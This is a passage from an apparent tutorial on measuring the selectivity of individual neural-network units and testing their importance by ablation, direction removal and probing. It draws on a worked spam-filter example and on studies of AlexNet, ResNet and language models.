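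Many units have a high CCMAS partly because a typical unit's activation is at or near 0 for most images. Its mean activation outside the class is then tiny, so a moderate response to the class is enough for a high score. The same unit can score highly for several classes. One fc7 unit had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, which made up 14% of them. On average, fc7 units scored 0.85 for their best class and 0.83 for their second best.

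Precision can also mislead. A unit in layer fc6 had a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed them. But the data contained 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so recall was only 0.05. Gale and colleagues also report the unit's highest informedness, 0.82, at a much lower threshold. The second row of the table gives estimated counts at that threshold.

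| Threshold | Butterflies above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| highest informedness | about 1,170 | about 86,000 | 0.013 | 0.94 |

These estimates are upper limits. The unit outputs 0 on 72 of the butterflies, so its recall can't exceed 0.94 at any threshold above 0. Since informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.12.

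Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were false alarms. The share is high partly because only one image in 581 showed a Monarch butterfly, so it does not by itself show that the unit is useless. With that frequency, their recall of 0.94 and false-positive rate of 0.12 imply a slightly lower share, 98.7%. Even if a unit responded to every butterfly and only 1% of other images, 85% of its responses would be false alarms.

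The 99% is the share of images activating the unit that are not butterflies, which equals 1 minus precision and depends heavily on the base rate. It is not a false-positive rate, although the paper's methods section defines "false alarm rate" that way. If 99% of non-butterfly images had activated the unit, its informedness could be at most 0.01.

The butterfly unit separates butterflies from other images better than the 99% figure implies, but less well than its precision of 0.98 implies. For a randomly chosen butterfly and a randomly chosen other image, the butterfly's activation is above the lower threshold and the other image's is below it about 83% of the time, so the AUC is at least 0.83. But no threshold gives both high precision and high recall. The highest recall that any unit in the network achieved without admitting images from other classes was 0.08, for a different butterfly unit.

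Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, but accept that this depends on how strictly one defines the term. They also examined units in two newer classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. One GoogLeNet unit had a mean activation of 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on other images, yet none of the 100 images that activated it most came from a bus class. That comparison is somewhat harsh because each photograph had only one label, so the analysis would count a street scene labelled as something else as an error even though it might contain a bus.

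### A unit that serves two conjunctions

Suppose the message unit also outputs 0.5 for a second conjunction, "agenda" with "minutes". This second pair activates it on 5 more spam messages and 380 more legitimate ones.

| Messages that activate the unit | Spam | Legitimate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" and "click" | 100 | 20 | 0.475 |
| "agenda" and "minutes", without the first pair | 5 | 380 | −0.45 |
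| either pair | 105 | 400 | 0.025 |

The first pair is strong evidence of spam, and the second is strong evidence of legitimate mail. Together they activate the unit on 52.5% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail, so its informedness is only 0.025. Its AUC is 0.51, its CCMAS is 0.02 and its precision is 0.21, barely above the base rate of 0.20. An analyst who ranked units by any of these scores would discard this one, although each conjunction is informative by itself.

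If the second pair produced an activation of 0.2 instead of 0.5, a histogram of activations would show two separate peaks. Informedness would return to 0.475 at a threshold of 0.3. Mutual information calculated over the three activation levels would be 0.26 bits, more than for the original AND unit. It would be the same if the second pair produced a stronger activation than the first, but then no single threshold would separate spam from legitimate mail well.

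When two pairs of features produce the same activation in a unit, no score based on that unit's output alone can distinguish them. The analyst has to identify the two conjunctions from the weights or from the messages that activate the unit, then score each group of messages separately. Other units may also distinguish the pairs, as in the overlapping codes that Adler and colleagues found.

When there are many classes, an analyst can list the ones a unit responds to. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) defines a class selectivity index using up to 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. The index weights each image by its activation and finds the smallest number of classes, M, that together account for a chosen share of the total weight. Its value is (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of images.

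The list of classes is more useful than the index. With 100 images, a unit that responds to one class scores 1, and one that responds to two unrelated classes scores 0.99. But the list covers only the strongest activations, so it would omit the second pair in the mailbox if that pair activated the unit weakly.

### Selectivity in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, investigated whether units become more selective as models grow, using language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to about 5 billion. None of these was an ordinary classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

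They first looked for units that recur in separately trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. They ran the same inputs through two models and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. Two units count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart. Larger models had more matches, but these made up a smaller share of all units. When the number of units grew tenfold, the number of matches grew only about three- to fivefold.

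The matched units became more selective with scale, while the others stayed unselective or became less selective. In the language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how far each unit's output weights favored a few words over the rest of the vocabulary. In the vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all.

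These measures differ from the scores for the message unit. The first measures a unit's effect on the output, not which inputs activate it. The second uses only the strongest activations, so, like the butterfly unit's precision, it can be high when recall is low. GPT-5.4's descriptions also had limited accuracy. When asked to predict which of ten new images would activate a unit, it was right 79% of the time.

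Dravid and colleagues ran a test that allows a comparison with the butterfly unit. They took a matched unit from a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and used its average activation to rank functions written in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6% of the text. They selected the highest-ranked functions until they had as much text as there was JavaScript, and this selection matched the real JavaScript with an F1 of 0.98. Because the two were about the same size, precision and recall were also both about 0.98. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript had an F1 of only 0.09, and a random selection had an F1 of 0.06.

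So a single hidden unit can separate one class from the rest almost perfectly, at least in a language model and for a class with distinctive syntax. The unit was chosen using other text, so its score isn't inflated by picking the best performer on the test data. But it is one example, selected because it looked promising, and it doesn't show how common such units are.

Dravid and colleagues suggest that larger models can give more of their important features a unit of their own, while less important features continue to share units. They report that the number of matched units didn't rise steadily with size in DINOv3, a family of vision models with extra constraints on the intermediate layers, so training methods may matter as well as scale. The results also show a weakness of averaging selectivity over a whole layer, because the average can fall even as a small group of units becomes more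 selective.

### Which scores and plots to report

The most useful plot is a pair of histograms, one showing the unit's activations on the class and the other showing its activations on everything else. Each needs its own vertical scale, because on a shared scale the bars for 1,241 butterfly images would be too short to see beside those for 720,000 other images. Reporting the share of inputs with an activation of exactly 0 as a separate number also helps. The histograms show whether the unit misses half the class, whether its activations have a second peak, and whether it identifies the class by being inactive.

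AUC summarizes well how a unit ranks the class above the rest, and a value far below 0.5 matters as much as one far above it. For a rare class, though, AUC should be accompanied by a precision–recall curve. Removing the labels from a random half of the butterflies would add about 620 images to the 720,000 others. The AUC would hardly change, but precision among the top 60 images would fall from 0.98 to about 0.49. This explains why AUC did poorly when Oikarinen and colleagues removed labels at random. The difference between mean activations, the numerator of CCMAS, also failed their tests.

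For any result that uses a threshold, it's best to publish all four counts of active and inactive inputs inside and outside the class. Readers can then calculate precision, recall and informedness, and recalculate precision for another base rate. The counts also prevent confusion when papers use different names for these measures. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, use "recall" for the share of active inputs that contain a concept, which corresponds to precision here. They also warn that samples made up of top-activating inputs and a few random ones give biased scores.

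With more than two classes, a bar chart of the share of each class that activates the unit shows which classes the unit responds to. Mutual information summarizes the chart in one number, but estimates from small samples tend to be too high, so it helps to compare them with values from shuffled labels. CCMAS is mainly useful for comparing results with older studies of ReLU networks, and should be reported with recall.

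Searching many units requires the same precautions as searching many conjunctions, including a final score on inputs not used to choose the unit, the class or the threshold. With 4,096 units and 1,000 classes, there are about 4 million unit-class pairs to search.

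## Checking whether the classifier relies on the unit

A hidden unit can separate spam from legitimate mail almost perfectly and still have no effect on the classifier's decisions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to Network Dissection, arguing that matching a unit with a concept doesn't show that removing the unit would change how the network handles that concept. The direct test is ablation, which removes the unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measures what changes.

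### Removing a unit and measuring the damage

In the mailbox filter, the AND unit has an output weight of 4 for spam, so it adds 2 to the log odds of spam on the 120 messages with both words. Suppose these messages have log odds of 1 with the unit and therefore −1 without it. After ablation, the filter classifies all 120 as legitimate. It misses 100 spam messages that it used to catch and lets through 20 legitimate messages that it used to block. Overall accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, but accuracy on spam falls by 50 points while accuracy on legitimate mail rises by 2.5. The analyst should therefore measure the change for each class separately.

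To test a conjunction, it also helps to separate messages that contain both words from those that contain one or neither. Ablating the AND unit changes the score only for messages with both words. If the scores of other messages change too, the unit has some other role, as a polysemantic unit would.

Ablating almost any unit harms the classifier's performance somewhat, so the effect needs to be compared with that of ablating similar units. The analyst can randomly choose 99 other units from the same layer that are active on a similar share of inputs and have a similar mean activation, then ablate each one separately. If ablating the unit of interest harms performance on spam more than ablating any of the 99, the p-value is 0.01. Without this matching, a unit that is active on half the inputs could look important simply because the comparison units are rarely active.

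The analyst should choose the class before looking at the results, because the worst-hit class can lose accuracy by chance. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the classifier is right on a random 4% of test images, with gains and losses equally likely. The worst-hit class would lose about 10 percentage points if there were 1,000 classes of 50 images each, and about 4 if there were 365 classes of 200 images each. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue more generally that studies of single units need hypotheses that the results could refute. One such hypothesis is that removing the AND unit lowers accuracy on spam with both words by more than removing any single unit does for 95% of the matched units.

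### Zero, the mean or a resampled value

Setting the activation to zero is only one way to remove a unit's information. The analyst can also fix it at its mean over the dataset, which is 0.06 for the AND unit, or replace it with the unit's activation on another message drawn at random. These choices change the log odds of spam differently:

| Replacement | 120 messages with both words | Other 880 messages |
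|---|---|---|
| zero | −2 | 0 |
| mean | −1.76 | +0.24 |
| resampled | −2 for 88% of draws, otherwise 0 | +2 for 12% of draws, otherwise 0 |

If a unit is always active, fixing it at its mean is a better test than setting it to zero. A unit that outputs 5 on every message gives the classifier no information about them, and fixing it at its mean changes nothing. But if its output weight for spam is 1, setting it to zero lowers the log odds of spam by 5 for every message, which could ruin the filter's accuracy.

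For a unit that is usually at 0, substituting the mean can be worse than substituting zero. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they removed more units, the networks lost accuracy faster with the mean than with zero. This may be because the mean causes more total change. In the table, the sizes of the changes add up to 422 for the mean and 240 for zero, because the AND unit never produces the mean, so substituting it affects every message.

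Resampling uses only values that the unit actually produces, but it requires several draws per message, and the new value may still be unrealistic in combination with the other units' activations. If the three methods disagree, the analyst should check how often the unit is at 0 and report all three results.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are more important than others. They studied a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated its CCMAS, set the unit to zero, and measured how the network's test loss changed.

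In the digit network, CCMAS had a rank correlation of 0.095 with the damage from removing a unit, and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Some of this may reflect depth, because units in later layers were more selective and mattered less. When the researchers analyzed each layer separately, they found the negative relationship mostly in early layers and not at all in later ones. Mutual information gave similar results. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

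They measured damage as an average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and measured each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Because the 365 classes are equally common, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the overall average by only 0.14 points.

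For more than half the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 200 test images per class, this is well above the 4 points that chance might produce in the earlier example. Removing a selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less but accuracy on the worst-hit class more, so the two studies' measurements are compatible.

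Selectivity still doesn't reliably predict which class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is ablated. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks and used it to predict that class for units in two others. Given each unit's CCMAS for every class, it was right about 38% of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but an analyst who used it instead of ablation would usually name the wrong class.

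They also compared units with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. Removing a single unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. The control is useful because the researchers picked out the worst-hit class in both cases. But because a random direction combines all the units, it doesn't match any one of them in how often it is active.

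How much a classifier depends on single units also varies with its training. Zhou and colleagues trained one network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and found that removing any one unit then caused a much smaller loss of accuracy on the class it affected most. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units reduced accuracy faster in networks trained on randomly labelled data than in other networks. A large effect from removing a unit in an overfitted network may therefore not recur in one that generalizes well.

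### Twenty units and a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how few units a single class can depend on. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 place categories. For each class, they set one unit at a time to zero and ranked the units by how much this hurt performance on training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images, so that choosing the most damaging units could not inflate the result.

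The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy for ski resorts measures how well the classifier tells them apart from all other places, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
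| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page by Feucht and Bau (2024), reports that removing the snow unit alone lowered it by 9 to 10 points. The network misses more ski resorts than these figures suggest, because accuracy here is the average of recall and the share of other places that the network correctly rejects. If it rejects nearly all other places both before and after units are removed, recall falls from about 63% to 28% without the top four units, and to 7% without the top 20. Removing the snow unit alone would lower recall by 18 to 20 points.

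The pattern held for other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to more classes tended to match a labelled concept better.

The experiment shows that a class can depend on a small group of units, but not that the group detects a conjunction. Snow, mountains, houses and trees could each add separate evidence for a ski resort, as words do in a linear classifier. To test for a conjunction, the analyst would have to remove the units separately and together, and check whether the separate effects on the class score add up to the combined effect.

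### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows whether a finished network uses a unit, but not whether it had to learn one like it. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − αS

The first term is the cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. S is the CCMAS averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The loss penalizes selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive.

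Twenty networks were trained for each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way had a mean CCMAS of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, mean CCMAS fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, mean CCMAS was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. Reducing mean CCMAS below about 0.10 made accuracy worse.

A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its mean CCMAS fell by a factor of 20, and a network similar to VGG-16, trained on the same dataset, lost about 1 point when its mean CCMAS fell by a factor of 10. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. In the ResNet18, even the smallest positive α tested lowered accuracy, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%.

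These networks therefore did not need as much class selectivity as ordinary training gives them. But a network can still rely on selective units that it did not need to learn. If a spam filter cannot have an AND unit that responds mostly to spam, training may spread the same conjunction over several less selective units. An ordinary filter with the AND unit could still lose half its spam detection when an analyst removes that unit. Leavitt and Morcos changed how networks learn, while Bau and colleagues removed units from a network that had already learned to use them, so their results don't conflict.

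The penalty might also have moved the selectivity into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest CCMAS. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Information about the class may therefore have remained easy to extract near the output.

A network could also lower its CCMAS by adding a constant to each unit's activations and correcting for it in the next layer. Leavitt and Morcos also used a method that ignores such shifts to compare whole layers, and still found differences between penalized and ordinary networks. Shifting could therefore explain only part of the fall in CCMAS.

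Later work suggests that selective units matter most early in training. Ranadive and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and found that class-selective units appeared in the first few epochs and then became less common. Removing them did more harm in that early phase than later. Penalizing selectivity from the beginning impaired training, while penalizing it later had little effect on final accuracy. A selective unit in a finished network may therefore be left over from an earlier solution.

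### Most of a unit's effect comes from ordinary inputs

Labels based on a unit's strongest activations can miss most of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured the combined change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

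Each of the most activating images still mattered about eight times as much as an average image. The total also includes every small change, whether it helped or harmed the prediction, and setting a constantly active unit to zero changes the loss on every image. Setting it to its mean activation instead might therefore have given the strongest activations a larger share of the total. Even so, the result is a good reason to look beyond the top images. One of the units responded to snow and skiing at high activations, but to dogs and similar animals at lower ones.

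Oikarinen and Weng also used replacement to test explanations. They predicted a unit's activation on each image from its explanation, replaced the real value with the prediction, and measured how much the loss changed. A score of 1 means the network behaves as it did with the real activations, and 0 means the explanation does no better than substituting the unit's mean activation. Three earlier methods that give a unit one short label, including Network Dissection, scored between 0.014 and 0.022 in the last block of the ResNet-50. A weighted sum of several concepts scored 0.073, so even the best of these explanations reproduced little of the units' effect.

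We can apply the same test to "free AND click" by setting the unit to 0.5 when both words are present and to 0 otherwise. For the AND unit, this leaves every output unchanged, so it scores 1. But a constant 0 is a better comparison for this unit than the mean. If we measure changes in the log odds of spam instead of the loss, always predicting 0 scores 1 − 240/422 = 0.43 without explaining anything.

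Oikarinen and Weng also labelled units in two vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, but they report these replacement tests only for the ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network. Zhou, Bau and their colleagues also measured the large class-specific losses in convolutional networks, so those losses may not carry over to transformers.

### Changing the input to test an explanation

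Another approach is to edit the input and check whether the classifier responds as expected from the explanation. Mu and Andreas tested the formulas from their search this way. They pasted parts of one picture into another, or inserted words into a sentence, and could change the network's prediction in the direction expected from a unit's formula.

Such an edit changes many units at once. If adding "click" to a message with "free" makes the filter call it spam, the cause could be the AND unit, a unit that responds to "click" alone, or both. The analyst can separate these effects by repeating the edit while holding the AND unit at its original activation of 0. If the log odds of spam rise by 3 in the first test and by 1 in the second, the AND unit accounts for 2 of the 3. With images, pasting in an unrelated object of the same size is a useful control, because a pasted patch has unnatural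 edges that could affect the prediction.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, started from the unit and generated the edited images automatically. They generated images with StyleGAN-XL, an image generator, and recorded the activations of 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They then fitted a linear map from those activations to the generator's code for each image. To test a unit, they gradually changed its activation, used the map to generate a new image at each step, and gave the new images to the classifier.

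Varying some units changed color or the length of a dog's snout, and a few of these changes altered the predicted breed. The researchers counted a unit as relevant to a class if varying it changed that class's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to several breeds, but no single unit had much effect on the probability of Border Collie.

This test shows what a unit's activation looks like in an image, but it doesn't isolate the unit's influence on the class, because the classifier processes each new picture from the beginning and many other units change as well. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the analyst can calculate the direct effect on a class score without an image by multiplying the change in activation by the output weight. The difference between this effect and the score's change on the generated picture comes from other units. Wehrheim and colleagues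 tested only generated pictures, and their method does not yet work for vision transformers.

### Why removing a unit may change nothing

If removing a unit doesn't change the classifier's labels, the classifier may not use that unit, or another unit may carry the same information. Suppose the spam filter has two identical AND units, each adding 1.5 to the log odds of spam on messages with both words, and the rest of the network gives those messages log odds of −1. If the filter labels messages as spam when the log odds are above 0, removing one unit lowers the log odds from 2 to 0.5 and leaves the label unchanged. Removing both lowers the log odds to −1, and the filter no longer labels the messages as spam.

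| Units kept | Log odds of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | spam |
| either one | 0.5 | spam |
| neither | −1 | legitimate |

Removing either unit alone changes none of the 120 decisions, but removing both changes all of them. An analyst who removed the units one at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that neither matters. Here, the log odds would show the effect of removing one unit, but they would not if a later unit responded the same way whether one or both were active.

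Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. It also reports that several units could represent the same feature. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes work by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed unimportant when they removed units one at a time, but beneficial when they removed them cumulatively.

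In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 30 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of artificial pattern, one smoother than the other. Half the units developed large weights on a small part of the input. The other half developed weights that alternated between positive and negative across the input. Removing either group alone still left the network's outputs for the two classes clearly separate.

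But accuracy fell to about 50%, because nearly all the inputs from one class fell on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Refitting only the output bias corrected this. For example, suppose group A adds 3 to the score for the first class and 1 for the second, while group B adds −1 and −3. The total scores are then 2 and −2, and a threshold of 0 separates the classes. Setting group B to zero leaves scores of 3 and 1, so the network assigns every input to the first class. Lowering the output bias by 2 changes the scores to 1 and −1.

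A large loss after ablation therefore doesn't prove that the missing units held information that the others lacked. In this example, fixing group B at its mean of −2 has the same effect as refitting the bias. An analyst who sets units to zero should report accuracy before and after refitting. Accuracy before refitting shows how the classifier behaves without the units, and accuracy after refitting shows whether the remaining units still separate the classes.

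### Scoring and removing groups of units

When several units together encode a conjunction, the analyst needs to score them as a group. One way is to train a linear classifier on the group's activations and calculate its AUC on new inputs. Comparing this AUC with the AUCs for random groups of the same size, and for the same units in an untrained network, shows whether it is unusual.

To test by ablation whether the classifier needs a group of units, the analyst ranks the units by their effect on training data, removes the top 5, 10 or 20, and measures how much performance drops on other inputs. The analyst can also keep only that group and remove all the other units, as Bau and colleagues did, to test whether the group is enough on its own.

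Ranking units by how much damage removing each one does can miss redundant units. In the filter with two AND units, a ranking by accuracy would put both last, but a ranking by log odds would find them. The analyst can also use greedy removal, which means removing the unit whose loss does the most damage, measuring all the others again, and repeating. Zhou and colleagues used this method on the AlexNet. Removing five units lowered class accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. Greedy removal can still miss a redundant pair, because neither unit appears important until the other is removed. Testing every pair is possible in a small layer, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs.

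Mele and colleagues chose groups of units without using class labels. They recorded whether each unit's activation was positive or negative on each input, then searched for the group whose patterns preserved the most information about the patterns of the whole layer. After they refitted the output bias, the selected groups of 8 or 12 units usually classified more accurately than random groups of the same size. With 22 of the 30 units, the choice made almost no difference. Late in training, the best very small groups came almost entirely from one of the two types of unit and the best larger groups from the other, so there may be no single list of the most important units.

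### Removing a direction

Removing a whole group can also damage conjunctions that share its units. In Adler and colleagues' network, the code for x₃ AND x₁₁ includes units 0 and 6, which also belong to the code for x₉ AND x₁₃. Removing a direction, or weighted combination of units, can be more precise. If h is the list of activations and u is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, the new activations are

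h′ = h − (u·h)u

Suppose three units compute ReLU(free + click), ReLU(free − click) and ReLU(click − free). No single unit is active only when both words are present, but subtracting the second and third units from the first gives 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The direction is therefore u = (1, −1, −1)/√3.

| Words in the message | Activations before | First minus the other two | Activations after removal |
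|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "free" only | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| "click" only | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| both | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.33, 0.67, 0.67 |

Only messages with both words change. But a later unit with a threshold of 1.2 could still detect the conjunction, because the first unit outputs 1.33 for messages with both words and at most 1 for the rest. After removing a direction, the analyst should therefore train a new readout to check whether the conjunction is still recoverable.

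The weights in u can come from a linear classifier trained to recognize the conjunction. Random directions are a suitable control, preferably ones along which the activations vary by a similar amount. As with single units, the analyst can fix the value along the direction at its mean instead of zero. Either method can produce negative activations, which later layers never receive from a ReLU, so these values may cause some of the damage.

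### Sparse probes and activation patterns

When a layer has thousands of units, sparse probing is a quick way to find candidates for ablation. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, and a k-sparse probe can use only k of the units. According to Feucht and Bau, Gurnee and colleagues used probes with k = 1 to find single units in the middle layers of language models that identified features such as Python code. In the early layers, they found many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features.

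Increasing k shows how many units it takes to recognize a conjunction accurately. If accuracy is high at k = 1, one unit may be enough, and if it keeps rising up to k = 10, the information is probably spread across several units. A probe can still mislead us about what a unit computes. Among the three units in the table, a one-unit probe would select the first, because a threshold of 1.5 identifies the messages with both words. But that unit only counts the words, and it is the probe that applies the threshold needed to detect the conjunction. A successful probe also doesn't show that the classifier uses the unit.

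If a class depends on some units being active and others inactive, the analyst can list the combinations. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, write a 1 for each unit that reaches its threshold and a 0 for each that doesn't, then collect the patterns that occur in each class. Their simplest example is an XOR network with one OR unit and one AND unit. For positive inputs, the OR unit is always active and the AND unit is always inactive. An analyst who looked only for active units would miss the AND unit's role.

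The method works best with few units. Yerrapati and colleagues also applied it to a digit classifier with 80 hidden units, which has about 10²⁴ possible patterns but only 60,000 training images, so a new image may well produce a pattern that never occurred in training. Their results for this network are only qualitative. In a larger network, it is more practical to choose about five units by probing or ablation and count how often each of their patterns (32 for five units) occurs in each class.

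Yerrapati and colleagues also state a theorem that a class's patterns determine exactly which inputs the network assigns to it. Their proof assumes that no two classes share a pattern, which can fail if the patterns cover only hidden units. For example, an OR unit outputs 0.5 for one word and 1.5 for two. If the filter calls a message spam when this activation exceeds 1, both kinds of message have the pattern 1 but receive different labels. When the size of an activation matters, a probe that uses the activations themselves is better.
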